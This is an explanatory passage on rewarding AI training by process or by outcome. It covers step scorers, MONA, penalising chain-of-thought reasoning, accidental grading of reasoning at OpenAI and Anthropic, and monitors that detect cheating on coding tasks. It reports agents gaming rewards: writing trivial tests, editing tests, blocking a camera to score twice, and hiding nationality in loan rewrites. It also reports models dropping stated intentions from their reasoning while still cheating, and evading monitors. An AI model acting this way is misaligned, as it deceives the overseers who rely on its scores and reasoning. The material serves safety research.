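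Six months later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI found a clear advantage for step labels. They used harder competition problems and collected about 800,000 human step labels. To make the labels more useful, they chose solutions that their current scorer rated highly despite a wrong answer. One model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. The step-trained scorer picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the answer-trained scorer and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer.

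Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study mainly to the amount of data. In their results, training on a few step labels worked about as well as training on many answer labels, and step labels did better only as their number grew.

### Choosing answers and training on scores

This experiment tested only selection. The OpenAI researchers chose not to use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so that model had no opportunity to adapt to the scorer, as it could have during training.

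A flaw in a scorer can do more harm when its scores are used to train a model than when they are used only to choose among solutions. Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains a trick that earns a higher score than any honest solution. If the scorer chooses among 1,860 solutions, the trick will appear in the batch about 17% of the time, and the other 83% of choices will be unaffected. But if each round of training doubles how often the model uses the trick, most solutions will contain it after 13 rounds.

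Training also leads the model to write solutions unlike those the scorer learned from, and the scorer is less reliable on these. Zheng and colleagues warn that a scorer can do well on a fixed test of spotting errors and still guide a model badly. The usual tests of scorers are of this kind.

### Why many developers went back to checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on mathematics, coding and logic problems without scoring its steps. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and a program checked the answers or ran the code against tests. The model was rewarded only for passing these checks and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. During training, its accuracy on a well-known school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to check its own work and try other approaches,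 though nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project and gave three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

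The researchers still found step scorers good at ranking finished answers, but thought the benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the extra resources. They said their failure didn't prove the approach couldn't work. They also suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would stop a model from finding better methods. Prendergast makes a similar argument for paying by results when the employer doesn't know the best way to do the job.

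Two of DeepSeek's three objections apply to any process reward for general reasoning, but the one about reward hacking applies to any learned scorer. For reasoning tasks, the company also chose not to use learned models that judge answers. It did use learned models to reward general helpfulness in its later R1 model, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it found that more could lead to reward hacking. R1's training also included a small process reward, calculated by a program, for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly less accurate.

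*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that scoring steps with a learned model makes training vulnerable to gaming again, a weakness that checkable answers had removed. It proposes having programs check the steps instead. A program can confirm that 6 × 8 is 48 or that a piece of code receives the type of data it needs, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether a legal argument follows.

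The survey by Zheng and colleagues also rates outcome rewards as the hardest to game, because they rest on verified answers. This is plausible, but the survey's evidence for it is weak. In OpenAI's data, the length of individual steps varied more than the length of whole solutions, with standard deviations of 71.7 and 50.6 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That suggests models have room to pad their steps, but it doesn't show that they do. The survey rates fixed rules as the easiest rewards to exploit if the developer specifies them badly. A maths model can't alter the answer key, but the coding agents that edited tests or looked up published fixes had access to what their work was checked against.

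### How models game step scores

The simplest way to inflate a solution's score is to add steps that are true but useless. The third solution to the baker's problem gives the wrong answer of 22. If the model adds six lines such as "There are 6 trays" and "We need to find how many rolls are left", each scoring 0.99, the average step score rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and the total from 1.94 to 7.88, but the answer is still wrong.

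Labelling rules can make this worse. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) rates correct but redundant steps as "OK", including encouragement such as "Good job!" If a developer then counts "OK" steps as correct, a model can pad its solutions without penalty.

Multiplying the scores, or using only the lowest one, removes the reward for padding. With the six extra lines, the product for the baker's problem stays at about 0.05 and the lowest score at 0.06. But multiplication gives a model a reason to leave steps out, since every extra step can lower the product. It also doesn't stop a model from learning which style of writing the scorer rates highly.

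In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found this happening with multiplied scores. They trained small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems, basing the reward on either the answers or a learned scorer's step scores. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 31% of a set of primary-school problems when trained on step scores alone, compared with 71% when trained on answers. The 7-billion-parameter model solved about 92% either way. The larger model may have been less affected by the scorer's biases, or the problems may have been too easy for it for the biases to matter.

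The researchers also had a second, independent scorer rate solutions to especially hard problems. The model trained on step scores averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in its training but only 0.03 from the independent one. A model trained with a more cautious method averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models got under 2% of the answers right, so the 0.51 didn't reflect better answers. In one example, the model trained on step scores restated a geometry problem at length and worked through neatly formatted, numbered steps, but got the wrong answer. This resembles the loan officer's cosmetic compliance.

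Scorers are also least reliable on hard problems, where developers need them most. The step scores in this study matched the correctness of the answers fairly well on standard competition problems, but many correct solutions to harder ones got low scores. Human labels may not solve this, because annotators can struggle to follow advanced solutions and may mark down a valid step they don't understand. If a similar model provides the labels instead, the scorer may reward the mistakes that model misses.

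### Combining the two rewards

Agrawal and colleagues designed their more cautious method to use step scores only when checking answers teaches the model nothing. Many developers reward each solution by how much it beats the average for the same question, as DeepSeek did. If all the solutions fail, none beats the average, and the model gets no guidance. A model that solves a problem one time in 20 will fail all 16 attempts about 44% of the time. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward on 45.6% of the training problems, and still got none on 39.9% after one full round of training on answers.

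The VeriGate method ignores the step scores whenever a question has both right and wrong solutions. When all the solutions are wrong, it rewards each step according to its own score and those of later steps, compared with the average for that question. A bank's conduct gateway works in the opposite order, with conduct before results.

| Share of problems solved | Answers only | Step scores only | VeriGate |
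|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, primary-school problems | 71.1% | 31.2% | 72.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, competition problems (MATH-500) | 39.8% | 14.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, competition problems (AMC) | 15.1% | 3.6% | 27.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, primary-school problems | 92.3% | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, competition problems (MATH-500) | 61.7% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
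| 7 billion parameters, competition problems (AMC) | 42.2% | 41.0% | 45.8% |

Most of the gains over training on answers are small. Much of the protection against gaming seems to come from the rule that answers take priority. When the researchers applied that rule to the method that had fallen to 31%, its accuracy on primary-school problems recovered to 71%.

Comparing solutions with the average for the same question also gives some protection, because a trick that raises every solution's score by the same amount brings no extra reward. But a new trick appears in only a few solutions at first, so it can still raise their scores above the average.

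An experiment with an even smaller model produced almost the opposite result. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on primary-school problems with five mixtures of the two rewards. For three of the mixtures, they also judged the model's reasoning on 45 of the test questions.

| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Problems solved | Logically sound solutions, out of 45 |
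|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% | 10 |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% | 27 |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% | – |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% | – |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% | 18 |

In Palandye and colleagues' study, rewarding steps alone gave the most right answers, 10 percentage points more than rewarding answers alone. In VeriGate's smallest model, rewarding steps alone lowered accuracy by 40 points on the same kind of problem. The models and training methods differed, but the source of the step reward probably explains much of the gap. Palandye and colleagues used a program instead of a learned scorer. It rewarded the share of calculations that matched a worked solution, so a model couldn't earn the reward through style, and it penalized solutions more than one and a half times as long as the worked one.

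This kind of check needs a worked solution to every problem, and it can penalise a better method. Someone could solve the baker's problem by halving each tray to get 4 rolls, then multiplying by 6 to get 24. If the worked solution multiplies 6 by 8 first, the check would count the halving step as wrong.

The mixture with only 10% of the weight on steps did worse than rewarding answers alone. The researchers suggest that the two rewards conflicted, but the difference could also be ordinary variation between training runs.

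### More right answers or better reasoning?

The models rank differently in the last column of the table than they do on accuracy. The model that got the most answers right had the fewest sound solutions, and its solutions were also the furthest from the expected length. The paper's abstract credits step rewards alone with better reasoning, but its detailed results contradict this. With only 45 questions, the difference between 10 and 18 sound solutions could be due to chance, though the difference between 10 and 27 almost certainly isn't. A small reward for the answer may have kept the model from making correct but irrelevant calculations.

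In another experiment, step rewards barely changed accuracy but had a large effect on reasoning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, tested whether models follow the reasoning a problem requires or fall back on familiar habits. They changed the rules of arithmetic in 472 competition problems, for instance by putting addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14.

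| Model | Feedback in training | Normal rules | Changed rules | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Answers | 68.0% | 38.1% | 29.9 points |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Steps | 69.9% | 58.7% | 11.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Answers | 79.2% | 43.6% | 35.6 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Steps | 81.1% | 73.4% | 7.7 points |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Answers | 46.4% | 22.0% | 24.4 points |
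| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Steps | 47.8% | 36.8% | 11.0 points |

Step feedback raised scores by a point or two on the normal problems and by 15 to 30 points on problems with changed rules. The models trained on answers often restated the new rule correctly but then calculated with the old one. The researchers argue that when a shortcut and real reasoning both give the right answer during training, both earn the same reward if only answers are checked, whereas checking each step can rule out the shortcut.

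This is decent evidence that step feedback discourages shortcuts, but this kind of shortcut isn't harmful optimisation. A model that uses the usual order of operations out of habit isn't raising its score at anyone's expense. The problems are also artificial, and Chen and colleagues tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Fan and colleagues' work on scorers suggests why results from mathematics may not carry over to less orderly tasks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check a solution step by step, then judge whether the final answer was right, and they rewarded only that final judgement. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the model's score for finding the first wrong step in mathematics from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A larger scorer trained on OpenAI's human step labels scored 56.5, though it was built on an older model.

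On tasks where an AI agent uses tools over many turns, the same training raised the share of first errors found only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The researchers expected a smaller gain where the outcome depends less on whether each step is right. Roughly, they prove that the scorer's reasoning must contain at least this much information about the steps:

uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning − uncertainty left by the scorer's errors − uncertainty about the outcome once the correctness of every step is known

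In mathematics the last term is close to zero, because a solution with no wrong steps has the right answer and one with a wrong step usually doesn't. If an agent can succeed through bad steps or fail despite good ones, the term grows and the guarantee weakens. A scorer trained on outcomes therefore gets the weakest training signal about bad steps in the situations where reward hacking succeeds.

None of these experiments gave the model being trained a forbidden way to raise its outcome reward, such as editing a test. *FindTheFlaws* treats it as an open question whether step feedback will work as well in fields such as medicine and law, where errors are less clear-cut than in mathematics.

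Uesato and colleagues expected the two kinds of feedback to differ more outside mathematics, because in other areas bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users might get higher satisfaction ratings than one that treats them honestly.

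## Does judging an AI system's actions or reasoning stop reward hacking?

Judging an AI agent's actions before anyone knows their results can stop some reward hacking, but in the main experiments it worked only when the researchers also stopped later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. Judging a model's written reasoning is riskier, because the model may stop stating its bad intentions but keep cheating. Most of the evidence comes from small models and simple tasks, but these tasks, unlike those in the mathematics experiments, gave the models a way to cheat.

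### The safety argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed "approval-directed" agents in 2014. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly, instead of the one that leads to the best measured result. In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, turned this into a general case for supervising process. They give most of the credit to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, the first author of DeepMind's comparison of step and answer feedback. Their argument runs roughly like this:

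1. Developers can't specify everything they want from an AI system, so they reward measures of whether things seem good.
2. A capable enough system will raise those measures by tampering with sensors, corrupting institutions or doing other harm, if that is easier than doing the job.
3. People can often tell that a plan is sound before they see its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.
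4. Developers can divide long tasks into short steps that a person can judge one at a time.
5. If they train a system only on judgements of those steps, it has no outcome measure to game.

Dividing up the task is probably the hardest part. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of reviewing research on whether someone should take iron supplements. The system would find studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. A person could check every stage. It is much less clear how to divide up designing a drug or running a company, where the value of a step can depend on everything that came before it.

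The conclusion is also a little too strong, because the overseer's judgement is a proxy too. Training a system on approval can reward it for proposing steps that look better than they are. The argument works only if gaming approval does less damage than gaming results, which seems plausible when each step is small and someone checks it before the system takes it.

Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that developers will feel pressure to return to rewarding outcomes. Training a whole system on its final score will almost always improve that score, which is why researchers in image recognition and language processing abandoned more structured systems. But some tasks, such as making 30-year forecasts, don't produce results soon enough to train on. Process supervision could be useful for these tasks even if reward hacking were not a concern.

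### Would such an agent get anything done?

Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, developed a different version of Christiano's idea, in which the system thinks without access to the internet or to people and then proposes a step such as sending an email. Auditors assess a small share of these proposals before anyone carries them out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to the proposal being assessed. Ought wanted people to understand each component of the system, whereas Karnofsky would let the system think for hours in a way nobody could follow, as long as people judged what it proposed to do.

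Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, agrees that this approach would solve one real problem. Developers could otherwise reinforce an agent for quietly acquiring money or influence, because both help it do well at almost any task. Training that ignores what happens after an action can't reward the agent for the money or influence the action brought in.

His main objection is that the agent might be close to useless. Suppose it is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This could be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell. An agent trained this way isn't trying to make the aeroplane fly, so the auditor has to pick out the useful proposal from thousands that look just as sensible. To do that well, the auditor might have to redo much of the project.

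Auditors have similar trouble judging requests for information. An agent might ask to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can't see whether the agent is unsure, so training rewards requests that look informative to the auditor, even if they wouldn't clear up the agent's confusion. Auditors would also reject good ideas they didn't understand. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players, who later considered it brilliant. Someone approving each move would probably have rejected it.

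Byrnes also worries that an agent could develop long-term goals of its own while thinking, because predicting what auditors will say involves predicting the future. Karnofsky replies that this seems noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding an agent for unintended results. They disagree about how much work remains once developers stop accidentally rewarding bad behaviour.

There are decent replies to the objection about usefulness. Judging a plan is usually easier than coming up with one, and the agent can explain its proposal. Mistakes also needn't build up. Rohin Shah, who works on the method at Google DeepMind, gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu, but would then see where the agent had ended up and approve going back. Byrnes also limits his claim to systems that learn mostly by trial and error with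 their own model of the world, and says it might not hold for language models. Still, none of this shows that an overseer could guide a long engineering project, and the experiments so far have not involved anything like one.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), and tested it. The agent learns only from the reward for its current action, but part of that reward is based on an overseer's opinion of where the action leads.

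Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise the expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² · r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

and so on to the end of the task. Here sᵢ is the situation at step i, aᵢ is the action, r is the reward, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA maximises only

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

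For example, an agent might first write tests for a program, then write the program and earn a score for passing those tests.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's score for the tests | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Later score for passing them | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| What ordinary training counts when the agent writes tests (γ = 1) | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| What MONA counts when the agent writes tests | 0.8 | 0.7 |

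Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easy, while MONA favours thorough ones, even though the overseer only slightly prefers them. Under MONA, the agent still learns to pass its tests, but it gets no reward for making them easy to pass.

MONA makes two changes. It rewards the agent according to an overseer's judgement of its action, and it stops later results from affecting how strongly training reinforces that action. To separate these changes, Farquhar and colleagues gave MONA agents and ordinary agents the same rewards in their main experiments. Both received a reward or penalty for how they carried out the first step, so any difference between the methods came from the second change.

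### Three tasks with a way to cheat

In the first task, the one in the example, the agent was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. It wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests.

In the loan task, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, including indirect ones. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that followed the rules could therefore get about 70% of decisions right, and one that conveyed nationality without being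 detected could do better.

The last task was a computer game on a small grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera, push in a second box and score twice. It gained 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 points for each move. The game lasted at most 50 moves, so pushing in the second box always raised the total score.

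| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code | Higher score on its own tests, worse code on independent tests | Lower score on its own tests, better code on independent tests |
| Reviewing loans | Nearly all decisions "right", using nationality | About 70% right, without using nationality |
| Pushing a box past a camera | Cheated in 91.5% of games, played as intended in 7.7% | Cheated in none, played as intended in 99.9% |

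The loan result is the most informative about process rewards. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the monitor, with an average penalty below 0.002 out of 1. But their performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, so they were still using it. The rewritten applications looked clean but still conveyed nationality. In this task, penalizing the visible process did not stop the agents from using nationality as long as the reward for results could still influence how they rewrote the applications. The same penalty was enough once the researchers removed that influence.

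The penalty probably didn't teach the agents to hide what they were doing. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed it, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and the results hardly changed. They suspect that the model already avoided the subject because of its earlier training. This weakens the case that monitoring caused the concealment, but a summary that doesn't mention nationality is still no better as evidence of a fair decision.

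#### What MONA costs

MONA earned less reward on the first two tasks, but this wasn't a real loss, because the cheating agent got its extra reward from writing trivial tests and using nationality. A developer who saw only the scores would still have preferred the cheating agent.

Judging actions by an overseer's approval would reduce performance on tasks where the outcome measure is sound and the best strategy is one no overseer would think to approve. The researchers designed all three tasks so that ordinary training would lead to cheating, so the experiments don't show how large that loss is. However, Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals how well a given expert would do from that point on, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert on average. The agent can do better than the expert because it looks for the action after which the expert would do best, which may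 not be the one the expert would have chosen. If the overseer had perfect foresight, the agent would match the best possible agent.

In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still spot and correct most reward hacking. That advice looks weaker now, because by September 2026 Rogero was describing agents that explicitly reason about fooling the grader and sometimes mention an instruction not to cheat while ignoring it.

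But MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In their blog post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that their coding agent sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test, which they discouraged by penalizing long code. Today's coding agents can often cheat in a single action too, for example by editing a test. Developers decide what counts as one step. A larger step gives the agent more room to cheat within it, but a smaller one gives the overseer more to judge and the agent less room to plan.

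The method also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid harmful plans. Each step of such a plan could look good to the overseer by itself, and the agent could pursue the plan for reasons other than the reward.

### Who supplies the approval?

An overseer will be tempted to judge an action by trying it out. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They gave each rewritten application to a copy of the model that no longer learned, and based approval on whether the copy made the right decision. Reward hacking came back, even though the agent was still learning from one step at a time. The agent soon learned to word applications so that the copy's decisions reflected nationality.

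In MONA, approval has to depend on whether an action seems like a good idea, not on what happens when someone tries it. This rules out some of the easiest ways of scoring steps, including the method from mathematics of having a model finish a solution many times from each step and counting how often the answer is right, because such a score would bring back the outcome reward.

Basing approval on a forecast can still let results influence the reward. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market whether a rewritten application will lead to a correct decision. The traders may notice the hidden clue about nationality, correctly predict that the decision will be right, and bid the price up. The overseer then approves the rewrite without knowing why the price rose. The safest overseer approves only steps that they could build on themselves, but this also limits the agent most. Farquhar and colleagues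 prefer an overseer who predicts how useful a step will be to the agent and approves it only if they understand why it would be useful.

In the camera game, the approval was close to ideal. The researchers calculated it from an agent that already played as intended, so the overseer knew the value of every move. Prendergast's theory favours paying for process when the overseer knows this much, but few real overseers do. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent often failed to finish the task unless it could also learn from rewards several moves ahead, but looking too far ahead brought back the cheating.

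Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing the ideal approval with a learned one. He first confirmed the original contrast using data released by Farquhar and colleagues, the source of the percentages in the table. This checked their analysis but did not rerun the neural-network experiment. He then trained simple classifiers to estimate how likely a move was to belong to intended play or to cheating, and used the difference between the two estimates as the approval reward. The best version never cheated, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games.

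That is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. An agent that fails at most things has few chances to cheat. Heath's longest runs had 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and more training might produce a competent agent that cheats or one that doesn't. Heath also ran most versions only once and did not repeat the two language-model tasks, which are more relevant to current AI systems.

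### Penalising what a model says it is thinking

A developer can also judge the chain of thought directly. In many models, it contains quite open statements of intent, including intent to cheat, so penalising such statements looks like an easy process reward.

In 2025 OpenAI researchers found that a model penalised for bad intentions in its reasoning can learn to stop stating them while it goes on hacking the reward. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) cites this finding as the reason for the company's policy of not grading the chain of thought when it trains reasoning models.

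The result makes sense if the written reasoning is another proxy. The developer wants the model not to intend to cheat, but can reward only the absence of words that express the intention. A model can earn that reward by giving up the plan to cheat or by leaving it out of the written reasoning. If cheating still earns the outcome reward, a model that cheats without writing about it gets both rewards. The loan officer faced the same choice when faking diligence was easier than doing real checks.

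Penalizing a model's reasoning also deprives the developer of a warning, which the loan example doesn't capture. Before the penalty, a developer could read the reasoning to find out that the model was cheating. Afterwards, the reasoning no longer reveals the cheating. So the visible process is useful as evidence partly because nobody has rewarded it. A developer could still reward process by judging the action a model proposes without judging its private reasoning, as Karnofsky's version does. The developer could then still use the chain of thought to detect attempts to please the overseer.

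This also raises doubts about process reward models, since scoring the steps of a mathematical solution is a way of grading the chain of thought. OpenAI's 2023 experiment avoided the problem by using the scores only to choose among finished solutions. Rewarding a model for correct arithmetic seems less likely to encourage concealment than penalising it for stating a plan to cheat, but the reward still depends on what the model writes.

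### What developers now do

OpenAI says it aims not to grade reasoning, but it has sometimes done so by mistake. In 2026 a new automated check found that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

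*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety group that saw an early draft, mostly agrees. The reviewer says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and OpenAI's standard measure of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning stayed about the same. But either test could miss a rare change.

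The reviewer considers a case in which the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked it down only then. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, these graders scored about 1.5% of attempts, so the penalty would apply to only 15 attempts in a million. In a very large training run, that could still teach the model not to mention the goal, while the average measures would hardly change. The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%.

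Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate error had affected a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's training. The earlier Claude Opus 4 was also trained this way, apparently because the company hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid it. Anthropic reported the later cases as errors, which suggests that it now means to avoid such training, although its safety case relies less on reading the chain of thought.

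Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random episodes would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has about a 0.02% chance of missing them all. But the smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. A bank that audits a small sample of loan files has the same difficulty detecting rare misconduct.

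A policy against grading the chain of thought may not be enough to keep it honest. Redwood's review of OpenAI notes that rewarding only a model's final output can also change how the model reasons. It adds that developers train new models partly on the output of old ones, which could pass on any habit of leaving things out of the chain of thought.

### Should a monitor learn from attempts or successes?

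Developers who judge actions instead of reasoning still have to decide what counts as a bad action. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that this choice matters a great deal. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to solve programming problems over up to three rounds. In some problems, the model could edit the tests.

They labelled the attempts in two ways. The attempt label marks any use of a shortcut, such as tampering with a test or writing in the expected answers, whether or not it worked. The success label marks a shortcut only if the code passed the visible tests and failed a hidden set. An agent that deletes one failing test and then fails another visible test gets only the attempt label.

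The researchers trained several kinds of monitor on each label. They measured how often a monitor gave a higher suspicion score to a bad attempt than to an acceptable one at the same problem. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. These are some of the results for problems with editable tests:

| Monitor | Trained on attempts, tested on attempts | Trained on successes, tested on successes | Trained on successes, tested on attempts |
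|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features of the finished files | 0.991 | 0.833 | 0.246 |
| The model's internal activity when asked whether it was truthful | 0.990 | 0.882 | 0.149 |
| The model's internal activity while it wrote the code | 0.981 | 0.968 | 0.650 |
| The model's internal activity when rereading the finished files | 0.998 | 0.927 | 0.133 |

Monitors trained to detect successful shortcuts did that well, but most of them rated attempted shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work. The training labels are probably the reason. In the test data for these problems, only 333 of the 2,478 attempted shortcuts met the standard for success. If the training data were similar, most attempted shortcuts in it were labelled as innocent.

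The gap was smaller when the model couldn't edit the tests, and some monitors then did well with either label. Also, 80% of the successes came from three problems. But the same reversal appeared when the researchers gave both kinds of monitor a similar range of bad examples, and again with a model from Meta's Llama family.

Using the attempt label means judging conduct whether or not it causes a bad result, while using the success label means judging it only after it has caused one. A bank that looks into skipped income checks only when a loan defaults is using something like the success label.

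#### Using the monitor as a penalty

Jiang and colleagues then subtracted a monitor's score from the reward while training the model. The reward was R − λψ, where R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 if it doesn't, ψ is the monitor's suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. One set of runs used a monitor that reads the model's internal activity as it writes code:

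| Size of penalty (λ) | Share of passing solutions that cheated | Honest passes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5 |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4 |

The smallest penalty had almost no effect. Even if the monitor assigns a 100% probability that a passing solution cheated, the solution still gets a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while an honest failure gets 0. That advantage disappears only when λ reaches 1. A modest payment for diligence failed for much the same reason in the loan officer example.

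The strong penalty also increased the number of honest solutions, though not all of them were correct. In the runs with strong penalties, 16% to 17% of attempts were honest and passed the hidden tests, compared with 3% to 6% without a penalty.

The kind of monitor also mattered. When the model was penalized by a monitor that checked only the wording of the files, it learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed. The monitor's score for telling cheating from honest work fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and the share of passing solutions that cheated rose back to 46%. A separate monitor of the model's internal activity, which was not used in that training, still caught 96% of those cheats.

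Monitors of internal activity also kept working when Jiang and colleagues used them to penalize the model during training, at least in runs of up to 360 steps. This is encouraging, because the same kind of pressure made stated reasoning misleading in OpenAI's work. But they trained only one small model this way and did not test deliberate attempts to evade the monitor. A more capable model trained for longer would have more chances to find what the monitor misses.

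## How far does evidence about bankers apply to AI systems?

Evidence about bankers is a good guide to how rewards go wrong in AI training, but a less reliable one to which remedies will work. Bank rules such as deferral and clawback rely on people thinking ahead about their pay, whereas training can change a model that never reasons about rewards. Some recent models do act on their predictions of what the grader will reward, and the banking evidence applies better to them.

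The case for learning from banks runs roughly like this:

1. Banks and AI developers both reward proxies.
2. Bankers and models both change their behaviour in response to rewards.
3. Banks and developers both check that behaviour imperfectly.
4. So a change to rewards that reduces harmful optimisation in a bank should also reduce it in AI training.

The premises are broadly true, but they don't establish the conclusion. A banker and a model could respond to rewards so differently that a remedy for one has no effect on the other.

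### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the main statement of the analogy between incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards. They start from the complete contingent contract, an ideal agreement that sets an agent's reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't think of every situation, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match these obstacles to the reasons developers misspecify rewards. In one of their examples, which also appears in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, developers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) also discusses the analogy.

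Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer from Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that developers may need to keep a reward low even when it is easy to measure. A self-driving car's reward for speed, for example, might have to stay low if its reward for accommodating other drivers is unreliable. They also suggest broader outcome rewards, by analogy with selling a firm to its manager, who then gains or loses from everything the firm does. A system that tags photographs for a social network could be scored on the network's size, its advertising revenue and any bad publicity. This might discourage offensive tags, but these measures are noisy, and a capable model might find harmful ways to improve its score.

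Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the objection that employees have interests of their own, whereas a model's goals come, in principle, from its designer. They answer that a conflict between model and designer can still arise whenever the stated reward differs from what the designer wants.

The other objection is that people are also restrained by norms outside their contracts. Someone paid for each box they carry across a room will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, because breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think outside penalties would be hard to apply to AI, but developers could build in something like guilt by having a system assign negative value to actions it predicts people will condemn.

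Language models have probably narrowed this gap since 2018, because they learn a great deal about human norms from text before reward training begins. Something other than the reward restrained both the loan officers and Vaid's agents. Loan officers on volume pay still declined about a fifth of applications, and few of the agents cheated when their instructions simply forbade it.

### Are the proxies and the checks alike?

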